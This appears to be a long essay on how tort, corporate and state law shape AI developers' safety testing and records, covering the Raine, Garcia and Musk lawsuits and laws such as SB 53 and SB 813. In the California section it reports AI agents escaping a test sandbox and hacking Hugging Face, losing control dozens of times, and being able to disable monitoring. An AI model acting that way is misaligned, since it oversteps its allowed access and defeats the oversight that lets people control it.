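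This gives agencies an incentive to keep their safety procedures vague. A precise, mandatory procedure exposes an agency to damages whenever an employee skips a step, whereas a vague guideline may preserve its immunity. It is hard to tell how often this incentive affects the rules agencies write, because they also have good reasons to leave their staff some flexibility.

Rosenthal defends the exception by arguing that voters can punish officials for bad policy and that jurors are poorly placed to judge how a government should divide scarce money. Neither reason applies well to an AI developer, because nobody outside the company votes for its leaders and it spends its own money. A federal agency deciding how much more testing a model needed before release could plausibly claim immunity for that decision, whereas a jury can fully examine the same decision by a company. In this respect, tort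 law should put more pressure on developers than on public bodies.

### What a developer gains by releasing early

Companies also have stronger reasons than public agencies to take risks. A developer that releases a model early may win customers it would otherwise have lost, whereas an official who approves a railway a year sooner gets no share of the freight revenue and has no rival agency that could approve it first.

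Competition can cause a developer to release too soon even if it expects to pay for all the harm. Suppose four more weeks of testing would prevent $20 million in expected harm but cost the developer $40 million in profit. If $35 million of that profit would go to rivals with equally useful and equally safe models, the delay would cost society only about $5 million, much less than the harm it would prevent. The developer would still release at once, because waiting would save $20 million in damages but lose $40 million in profit. An agency has no comparable reason to hurry because it doesn't lose profit when a release is delayed.

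Limited liability makes the judgment-proof problem worse. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but they normally don't have to pay its debts, so victims usually can't pursue them once the company runs out of money. Ramakrishnan points out that several frontier developers work closely with giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If such a partner only holds shares in a developer, it would usually owe the victims nothing, however rich it is.

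Unlike shareholders, as Rosenthal observes, taxpayers have to fund a city's damages without any such limit, and leaving the city is much harder than selling shares. In theory, this should make voters choose officials more carefully than shareholders choose investments. But voters rarely choose a mayor based on the city's legal budget, while large investors may watch a company's legal risks closely.

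### The business judgment rule

The people who run a company can also face lawsuits from its shareholders. In a "derivative" suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf for harming it, and any damages go to the company. Many of these cases are heard in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. Derivative suits are the closest corporate equivalent to judicial review, because judges examine how a board made a decision and often have its minutes as evidence.

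The business judgment rule gives directors strong protection when shareholders sue them over a business decision. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision would benefit the company. Unless the shareholders rebut this presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. The rule doesn't protect the company from claims by people its products injure, so a board could have a complete defence against its shareholders over a release that a jury found negligent.

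In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the company, arranged to sell it for $55 a share. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after he had spoken for about 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation study and hadn't read the merger agreement. Although the price was far above the market price of around $38, the Delaware Supreme Court held, three to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves.

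The decision alarmed directors and shows how liability can produce paperwork. Lawyers advised boards to hold longer meetings, keep fuller minutes and obtain "fairness opinions", in which an investment bank states that a price is fair. Some of this probably improved boards' decisions. But the bank often earns much of its fee only if the deal closes, so its opinion may be good evidence that the directors took care without being an independent check.

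Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. Boards continued to commission fairness opinions even though much of the threat that had encouraged the practice was gone. They may have wanted protection against other kinds of claims, or the practice may simply have become standard for respectable boards.

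Directors also seldom pay out of their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had done so. Insurance or the company covered the rest. Directors are therefore more like police officers in this respect than the difference between public and private organisations would suggest, although a lawsuit can still damage a director's reputation and take up months of work.

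### Blue Bell and Boeing

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it is less help to a board that never considered a danger. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge reviewed a settlement involving a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Directors can be liable if they set up no such system or deliberately ignore problems reported through it. A company can't excuse them from damages for either failure, because both count as bad faith rather than carelessness.

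The judge also called this perhaps the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law, and for two decades shareholders nearly always lost. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could get further when the company's main product was dangerous. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several warnings. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and its minutes didn't show that the warnings had reached it. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had to follow government food-safety rules and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this didn't amount to board oversight and allowed the case to continue.

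A similar case followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Before suing, shareholders used their inspection rights to obtain more than 600,000 pages of company documents. These contained little sign that the board had regularly discussed aircraft safety before the crashes, and no board committee was specifically responsible for it. In 2021, the judge inferred that Boeing would have handed over records of safety oversight if it had them, and refused to dismiss the main claim. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing also agreed to changes such as adding a director with aviation safety experience.

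This is the closest company law comes to *Chenery*. The lack of a record counted against the directors, which gives other boards a clear reason to discuss their most serious safety risks and minute the discussion. But the judges in both cases decided only whether the claims could proceed, and had to read the facts in the shareholders' favour. Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. A board that had received regular safety reports would probably have won, even if it had made a poor decision.

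It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Model safety is as central to a frontier developer's business as food safety is to Blue Bell's. However, Delaware judges are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring legal requirements than for misjudging business risks. A board that overlooks a danger no law addresses may therefore avoid liability, though new AI safety statutes should make that defence harder. In 2023, a Delaware judge held that officers have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so a head of safety who hides serious warnings from the board could also be liable.

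### What shareholders can inspect

Under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if there is some credible evidence of it. Since Delaware amended the section in 2025, the right mainly covers formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials that directors received. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which could mean emails. A board that fails to keep proper minutes may therefore make its private messages easier for shareholders to obtain.

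Shareholders don't get everything a safety reviewer would want. They may be unable to obtain a test report that never reached the board, and the company can require them to keep what they see confidential. People whom a model might injure have no right to inspect records unless they own shares.

The rules also protect the company's value first. The settlement money in the Boeing case went to the company, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims. Shareholders may favour a dangerous release if they expect large profits and can lose only their investment. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies has more reason to worry about a catastrophe, because it would damage all of them.

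OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares between them. For a developer worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is only $2 million.

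### Which findings about agencies carry over

Evidence about how organisations avoid lawsuits should carry over fairly well from agencies to companies, because any organisation that finds losing unpleasant has a reason to avoid them. If the auto-safety regulator NHTSA did turn from new standards to recalls because recalls were easier to defend in court, an AI developer might similarly favour forms of deployment that are hard to trace or that fall outside products liability. The profit motive would strengthen this tendency.

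Schwartz's work on police budgets probably also applies to companies. A large technology company may pay legal costs from a central account while the team that releases the model gets credit for its revenue. That team would then have little more reason to worry about a lawsuit than a police chief whose city covers every settlement. Chief executives can fix this by holding the people who approve a release responsible for its later costs. Small AI companies may be more like small towns if they need insurance to stay in business and the insurer is willing to set conditions.

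Courts reviewing agencies prefer to judge procedure over technical merit, and that preference should partly carry over to companies. Judges find a model's behaviour at least as hard to assess as air-pollution chemistry, so they may be tempted to accept an impressive safety file. But the plaintiff in a negligence case can call experts to challenge it, and the jury has no duty to defer to the company's experts the way judges often defer to an agency's.

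Governments' weak response to damages is a poor guide to how companies will respond. Levinson's argument depends on officials caring more about votes than money, and public bodies have immunities that developers lack. Companies are likely to respond more strongly, though not always by making their products safer.

Liability is more likely to make AI developers' internal files selective than to make them grow as environmental impact statements did. An extra page seldom hurts an agency in court, but a plaintiff's lawyer might read one from a company's files to the jury. Companies are therefore likely to document the steps they followed thoroughly and to write much less about their doubts.

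Taylor's finding that outside pressure gave environmental specialists their influence applies only weakly to AI companies, because opponents in his cases could sue before construction began. A safety engineer at an AI company can usually warn only that a poor report might cost the company money several years later, if the model injures someone and that person sues. She would have more influence if outsiders could read the safety case before the model was released and could delay the release.

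## What have lawsuits against AI developers revealed and changed so far?

Bereaved families, state attorneys general, campaign groups and Elon Musk have sued AI developers. By mid-November 2026, no court in the cases discussed here had decided whether a developer had tested a model carefully enough. Most of what the public has learned comes from complaints, which plaintiffs haven't yet had to prove. Some comes from sworn testimony, which may still be wrong.

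### The week of testing in the Raine case

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, helped him plan it, and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google announcement.

Florida's attorney general makes a similar allegation in a suit filed in June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state claims that safety staff asked for more time, that Altman personally overruled them, and that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". The *Washington Post* had already reported the rushed week in July 2024, based on accounts from OpenAI employees, and the company replied then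 that it hadn't cut corners. The lawsuits have so far added little to that story, except that OpenAI must now answer it in court.

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also relies on its testing before release, including its published scorecard for GPT-4o, which rated the model on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI tested separately for self-harm content, but nobody could tell from those four ratings how GPT-4o would behave over months of conversation with a distressed teenager.

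The allegation is damaging mainly because, on the Raines' account, OpenAI had planned to test for much longer. If it had only ever planned a week of testing, their lawyers could not show a jury a longer schedule. This gives developers an unfortunate reason to plan less testing. But if OpenAI recorded good reasons for shortening the schedule, those records could now help it. Discovery could show which tests it dropped, who agreed to drop them, and whether any of those tests might have revealed the problem.

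The case is still far from a verdict. In February 2026, the San Francisco court coordinated it with eleven others under one judge, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the judge agrees, the products liability claims would probably fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

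In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a related case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge ruled that a pending state suit over the same deaths was not enough reason to dismiss the federal one. He didn't decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### What Garcia decided

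Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

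Lawyers describe her ruling on products liability differently. According to the *National Law Review* article, she determined that the chatbot was a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

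The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling to get past a motion to dismiss, but the public learned little about how Character Technologies had tested the app.

### Skipped reviews in Musk v. OpenAI

The most detailed sworn evidence about release decisions came out in a lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning that purpose. The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

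Several witnesses discussed the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body responsible for reviewing new models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. CryptoRank reports that the model posed no major risk, but that Campbell wanted people to follow safety processes reliably.

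Musk's lawyers paid a third witness, the nonprofit expert David Schizer, $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer is evidence about good governance but not about whether Altman did this.

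Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

Journalists had reported versions of both the India and the legal-clearance stories before the trial. The lawsuit added sworn accounts that OpenAI's lawyers could challenge, which are better evidence than the press reports, though still disputed. If Murati is right, Altman used the lawyers' supposed approval as a reason to skip a review, which complicates Ramakrishnan's hope that company lawyers will push for more testing. A rule requiring the legal team to put every exemption in writing would have made Altman's statement easy to check.

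Associated Press' *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for filing his suit. The jury therefore never had to decide whom to believe. Musk said he would appeal.

Few plaintiffs could take a case like this to trial, as Musk did. He could afford years of litigation, and he wanted Altman removed, which made an ordinary cash settlement unlikely. Even he tried to settle with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, days before the trial, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If the whole case had settled, the jury and the public would not have heard these witnesses.

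### Eight states and five developers

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

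OpenAI responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve the model. The suits were a month old in mid-November, and their claims are still allegations.

Together with Florida's suit, these cases give plaintiffs nine chances to reach discovery. If each case had only a 30% chance of getting that far, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would is 96%. The true figure is lower because judges reading near-identical complaints may reject them for the same reason, but a developer facing nine suits should still expect opposing lawyers to read its files eventually.

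On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The nonprofits argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know of no reliable way to control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They want a court order rather than damages, and the Russian trade site Sostav reports that they want the order to halt further development.

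The nonprofits face an early hurdle, because private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. A judge is also unlikely to grant so broad an order. If one did, good safety records might not help the defendants much, because the nonprofits argue that no existing procedure is good enough.

### California and the models under test

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over models it was still testing. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledges the break-in. The dispute is about whether the company should have foreseen the danger and taken more precautions.

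According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that this testing is a public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people) and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Neither claim requires the company to have sold or released anything, so both cover internal deployment, which products liability normally does not.

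Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, The Vanguard USA reports. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI.

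OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A spokesman points to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and complains that California is singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). No court had ruled on the suit when these articles appeared in mid-November.

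Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that counted its incidents less carefully would have given him less evidence. This is the problem Wagner described, although Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so he is not simply punishing it for being open.

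The penalties could make this problem worse. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the 80 losses of control were the only violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. Misleading the public could cost far more, because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In an earlier California case, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for describing its testing too favourably than for losing control of its agents, and other developers might decide to say less about their procedures.

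### How an injunction differs from damages

California is seeking an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, it could be held in contempt of court. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could have two benefits: court-ordered safeguards and, through discovery, a fuller account of what happened.

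The state can act before a catastrophe happens, without having to estimate what it would cost. This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a judge can halt tests that risk more harm than the developer could pay for. A judge can also order the company to keep records and report to an outside monitor, which would directly create a reviewable procedure.

The threat of an injunction may do less than the threat of damages to encourage precautions before anyone sues. Suppose secure test environments cost $20 million a year. If a court would only order a developer to start paying for them, waiting three years for the order saves $60 million. But if the developer sees a 10% chance that the court will also suspend its testing during those years, at a cost of $1 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $100 million. That exceeds the savings, so the safeguards are worth buying now. California has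 also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the advantage of waiting.

Being sued gives a developer a good reason to improve its safeguards. California courts generally refuse an injunction if the misconduct is unlikely to happen again, so OpenAI's list of new safeguards is also a legal defence. To use it, the company must show a judge that the changes are real and will last, most obviously with written procedures and test results. Its lawyers may be more reluctant to produce documents that describe what remains unfixed.

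Florida's attorney general sought something even closer to judicial review, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted this, OpenAI would need outside review to build frontier models, and its safety engineers would gain the kind of leverage that Taylor's environmental specialists had.

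### What developers have changed

Developers have made many changes after lawsuits or incidents, but each change also had other plausible causes.

| Change | Lawsuit or incident beforehand | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT (September 2025) | Raine suit in August | Press coverage; California and Delaware attorneys general |
| OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests (October 2025) | Raine suit | The same, plus outside mental-health experts |
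| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | Garcia and other families' suits | News reports and questions from regulators |
| OpenAI published its own report and an independent one on the Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) | The break-in in July | Hugging Face's own disclosure; press; customers |
| OpenAI strengthened research safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (after July 2026) | The break-in and later state investigations | Staff, federal officials and similar incidents at competitors |
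| OpenAI introduced safety cases and stage-by-stage reviews, and agreed to access for four outside evaluators (by November 2026) | State suits in October; California's subpoena | White House accord; new statutes |

These changes differ in how much they affect deployment decisions. Parental controls protect some users, but OpenAI can add them without changing how it decides whether to release a model. Character.AI removed a feature from minors' accounts, much as the North Carolina officers made fewer stops after lawsuits. Adding emotional reliance to the standard tests changes procedure and addresses a danger close to the one the Raines sued over. The reviews and safety cases could matter most, but outsiders can't yet tell whether either has delayed a release.

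### Did liability cause the changes?

The timing suggests that the Raine suit influenced OpenAI's parental controls, but pressure from state attorneys general may have too. OpenAI announced the controls within days of the complaint and introduced them about a month later. In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about "deeply troubling reports" of chatbots' interactions with minors, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Both were reviewing OpenAI's planned restructuring, so they could threaten something worth far more to the company than the damages in one case. Later that month, Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

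These pressures are hard to separate because the lawsuit helped create the others. Reporters covered the complaint, and the attorneys general wrote ten days after it was filed. This resembles Epp's account of police reform, in which activists used lawsuits to attract publicity. If that happened here, the lawsuit made a difference even if OpenAI wasn't much worried about paying damages.

The damages alone may not worry OpenAI much. If each of the twelve coordinated cases cost it $100 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.14% of investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in the spring. But the number of possible claims is much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them will never have a claim against the company, but a few early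 verdicts could lead to many more suits. OpenAI published that estimate while the Raines were suing it, so fear of litigation hadn't stopped it from releasing an unflattering figure.

Meta, by comparison, changed its chatbots without a similar lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. Press and political pressure were evidently enough in that case, so they may have been enough at OpenAI too. Character.AI also cited news reports and regulators' questions when it explained why it was restricting minors. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but a company in litigation would probably avoid doing so.

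California's suit can't have caused OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face, since they came out in August and the state sued in November. OpenAI may have expected lawsuits by then, but a company worried mainly about discovery might have had its lawyers commission the outside investigation and kept the result privileged. OpenAI published the report. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, so OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy, as the Michigan hospitals found with patients who already knew they had been injured. If Bonta's complaint is accurate, OpenAI was much less forthcoming about the other incidents, which outsiders knew less about. We would expect that pattern from a company that weighs legal risk before disclosing anything, but the need to protect sensitive security details could also explain it.

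It is even harder to tell what led to the new release reviews. By November, OpenAI faced the Hugging Face fallout, the White House accord, new state laws and lawsuits from nine states besides California. In June, 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed documents about its policies and its models' tendency to flatter users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Staff had been asking for stronger reviews for years, and business customers have reason to care whether a supplier's agents might break into their systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law can push developers towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. That is plausible, but these events don't show how much negligence law contributed to the new reviews.

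The legal threat has more directly affected which records OpenAI must keep. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI deleted relevant files now, a court could hold that against it. But the demands cover only existing records and don't require the company to document future decisions.

Securities law gives developers a reason to create new documents. Before Anthropic can sell shares to the public, it has to file a registration statement, and investors can sue over a serious misstatement or omission without proving that the company was careless. In a November amendment, which the nonprofits quote in their complaint, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry can cover. It probably put this in writing partly because it feared lawsuits from investors.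 But a company can satisfy investors' lawyers by describing a danger in general terms, without disclosing what its safety tests found or why it released a particular model.

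## Which laws make a developer's liability depend on its records?

A developer with no record of its safety tests can still win an ordinary negligence case. But some laws require a record, others reward a developer for having one, and a new European directive makes it easier for an injured person to win when the developer has none.

Suppose a large developer releases a model with no written record of any safety test. A property company uses the model as an agent to run its buildings. The agent turns off a ventilation system to save electricity, and carbon monoxide from a boiler injures a tenant who has never used the model. The tenant sues the developer.

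### Duties to write and publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires certain developers to disclose their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

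A developer with no test record would struggle to write that summary honestly. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered by the heaviest duties, and the tenant gets none of it. But the attorney general doesn't have to wait for an injury or prove what caused it, so the state can penalize a developer that would escape liability in a tort suit.

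The developer must follow its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier to publish than a vague one. Public agencies face a similar problem when a mandatory safety rule removes their immunity.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general will enforce it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described the bill while it was pending, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version caps them at $1 million and $3 million, and its requirements are closer to those of California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't pose an imminent danger.

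SB 53 makes a developer disclose whether outsiders evaluated its model, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would help catch a published summary that sounds fine but has no records to support it. An auditor would presumably ask the developer for its test reports at the next audit. Under SB 53, missing records might go unnoticed until an employee reported the problem or somebody sued.

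### When breaking a law proves negligence

None of these penalties compensates the tenant, but she could try to use the developer's violation in her own case. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was designed to protect people from that sort of harm.

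Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, the court presumes that the defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the injury is of a kind that the statute was designed to prevent;
- the victim belongs to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

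The tenant would probably fail on the third condition, because one case of carbon monoxide poisoning is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Even after a disaster on that scale, the victims would have to show that the violation caused their injuries. That would be hard to show if the violation was a missing summary on a website and the injuries came from a ventilation system being turned off. They would have a better argument if the developer had promised in its framework to test how its agents handle building controls and then skipped the test.

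Complying with a statute usually helps a developer in court much less than violating one hurts it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. This makes particular sense for SB 53 because the developer writes the framework it must follow, so a judge who accepted that framework as proof of care would be rewarding symbolic compliance.

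Texas law presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards covering the risk in question, though the plaintiff can try to show that the standards were inadequate. Congress has set no such standard for frontier models.

### How California's safe harbour shrank

A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for companies that meet stated conditions. If one condition is an independent check of a developer's safety work, a developer that wants the protection needs records to show the checker. California's SB 813 originally proposed a generous safe harbour of this kind.

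The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the bill's first version, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. According to the committee's analysis, immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause, and the certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

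By May 2025, certification under California's SB 813 created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so a plaintiff could still win by proving otherwise (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrowed bill on September 9, 2026, and it still had a small effect on civil liability. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A judge would probably have let the jury hear about a serious independent audit anyway, so the clause may do little more than settle whether such audits are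 admissible.

A hypothetical example shows how much the incentive weakened. Suppose a developer expects one $20 million claim and has a 60% chance of losing it without an audit, for an expected cost of $12 million. An audit costs $3 million. If the audit were a complete defence, it would save the developer $12 million. If it created a presumption of reasonable care that cut the chance of losing to 35%, it would save $5 million and still be worth buying. If it were merely "relevant" and cut the chance to 50%, it would save $2 million, so the developer wouldn't pay for it unless it expected more claims or had another reason.

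The companion law, AB 1405, may do more for record-keeping. It requires auditors to register with the state and to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must cover the results, the audit's limitations, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and what the company did about any deficiencies. Anyone who was materially responsible for the audited work in the previous 12 months cannot take part in the audit. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits the law covers.

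A plaintiff could therefore find a detailed file at the auditor's office even if the developer had lost its own. This helps a developer with good procedures, but one with serious unfixed problems might prefer not to hire an auditor, and neither law requires it to. On September 18, Newsom ordered the state to implement both laws faster and asked for expert advice on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier developers.

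### Texas, Colorado and Illinois

Texas's AI law, also in force since January 1, 2026, protects a developer that discovers its own violation. The developer can do so through adversarial testing, for example, or through an internal review while substantially following the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a comparable one. The law is often described more broadly, as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's framework. The defence is a sensible answer to the fear that testing only produces evidence for the other side, because a developer can use the test that found the violation to defend itself.

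But the defence applies only when the Texas attorney general sues under that law, which mostly prohibits building or using AI with the intent to do specific wrongs, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. Our developer was careless but had no such intent, so it wouldn't need the defence. It also couldn't use it against the tenant.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act tied liability to records more closely. It covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and presumed that a developer who met its documentation duties had taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce it. On May 14, 2026, before the Act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband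 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In Illinois, SB 3444 proposed to protect developers from liability for the most serious harms if they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety reports. That is a poor bargain for potential victims, because publishing a report costs little compared with the liability it would remove, and the protection would cover careless releases. Such a safe harbour would certainly produce documents, but developers would need only to publish them, and would have less reason to care whether the tests were any good.

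### Europe's rules of evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes what happens when a developer's records are missing. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Injured individuals can sue in national courts without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

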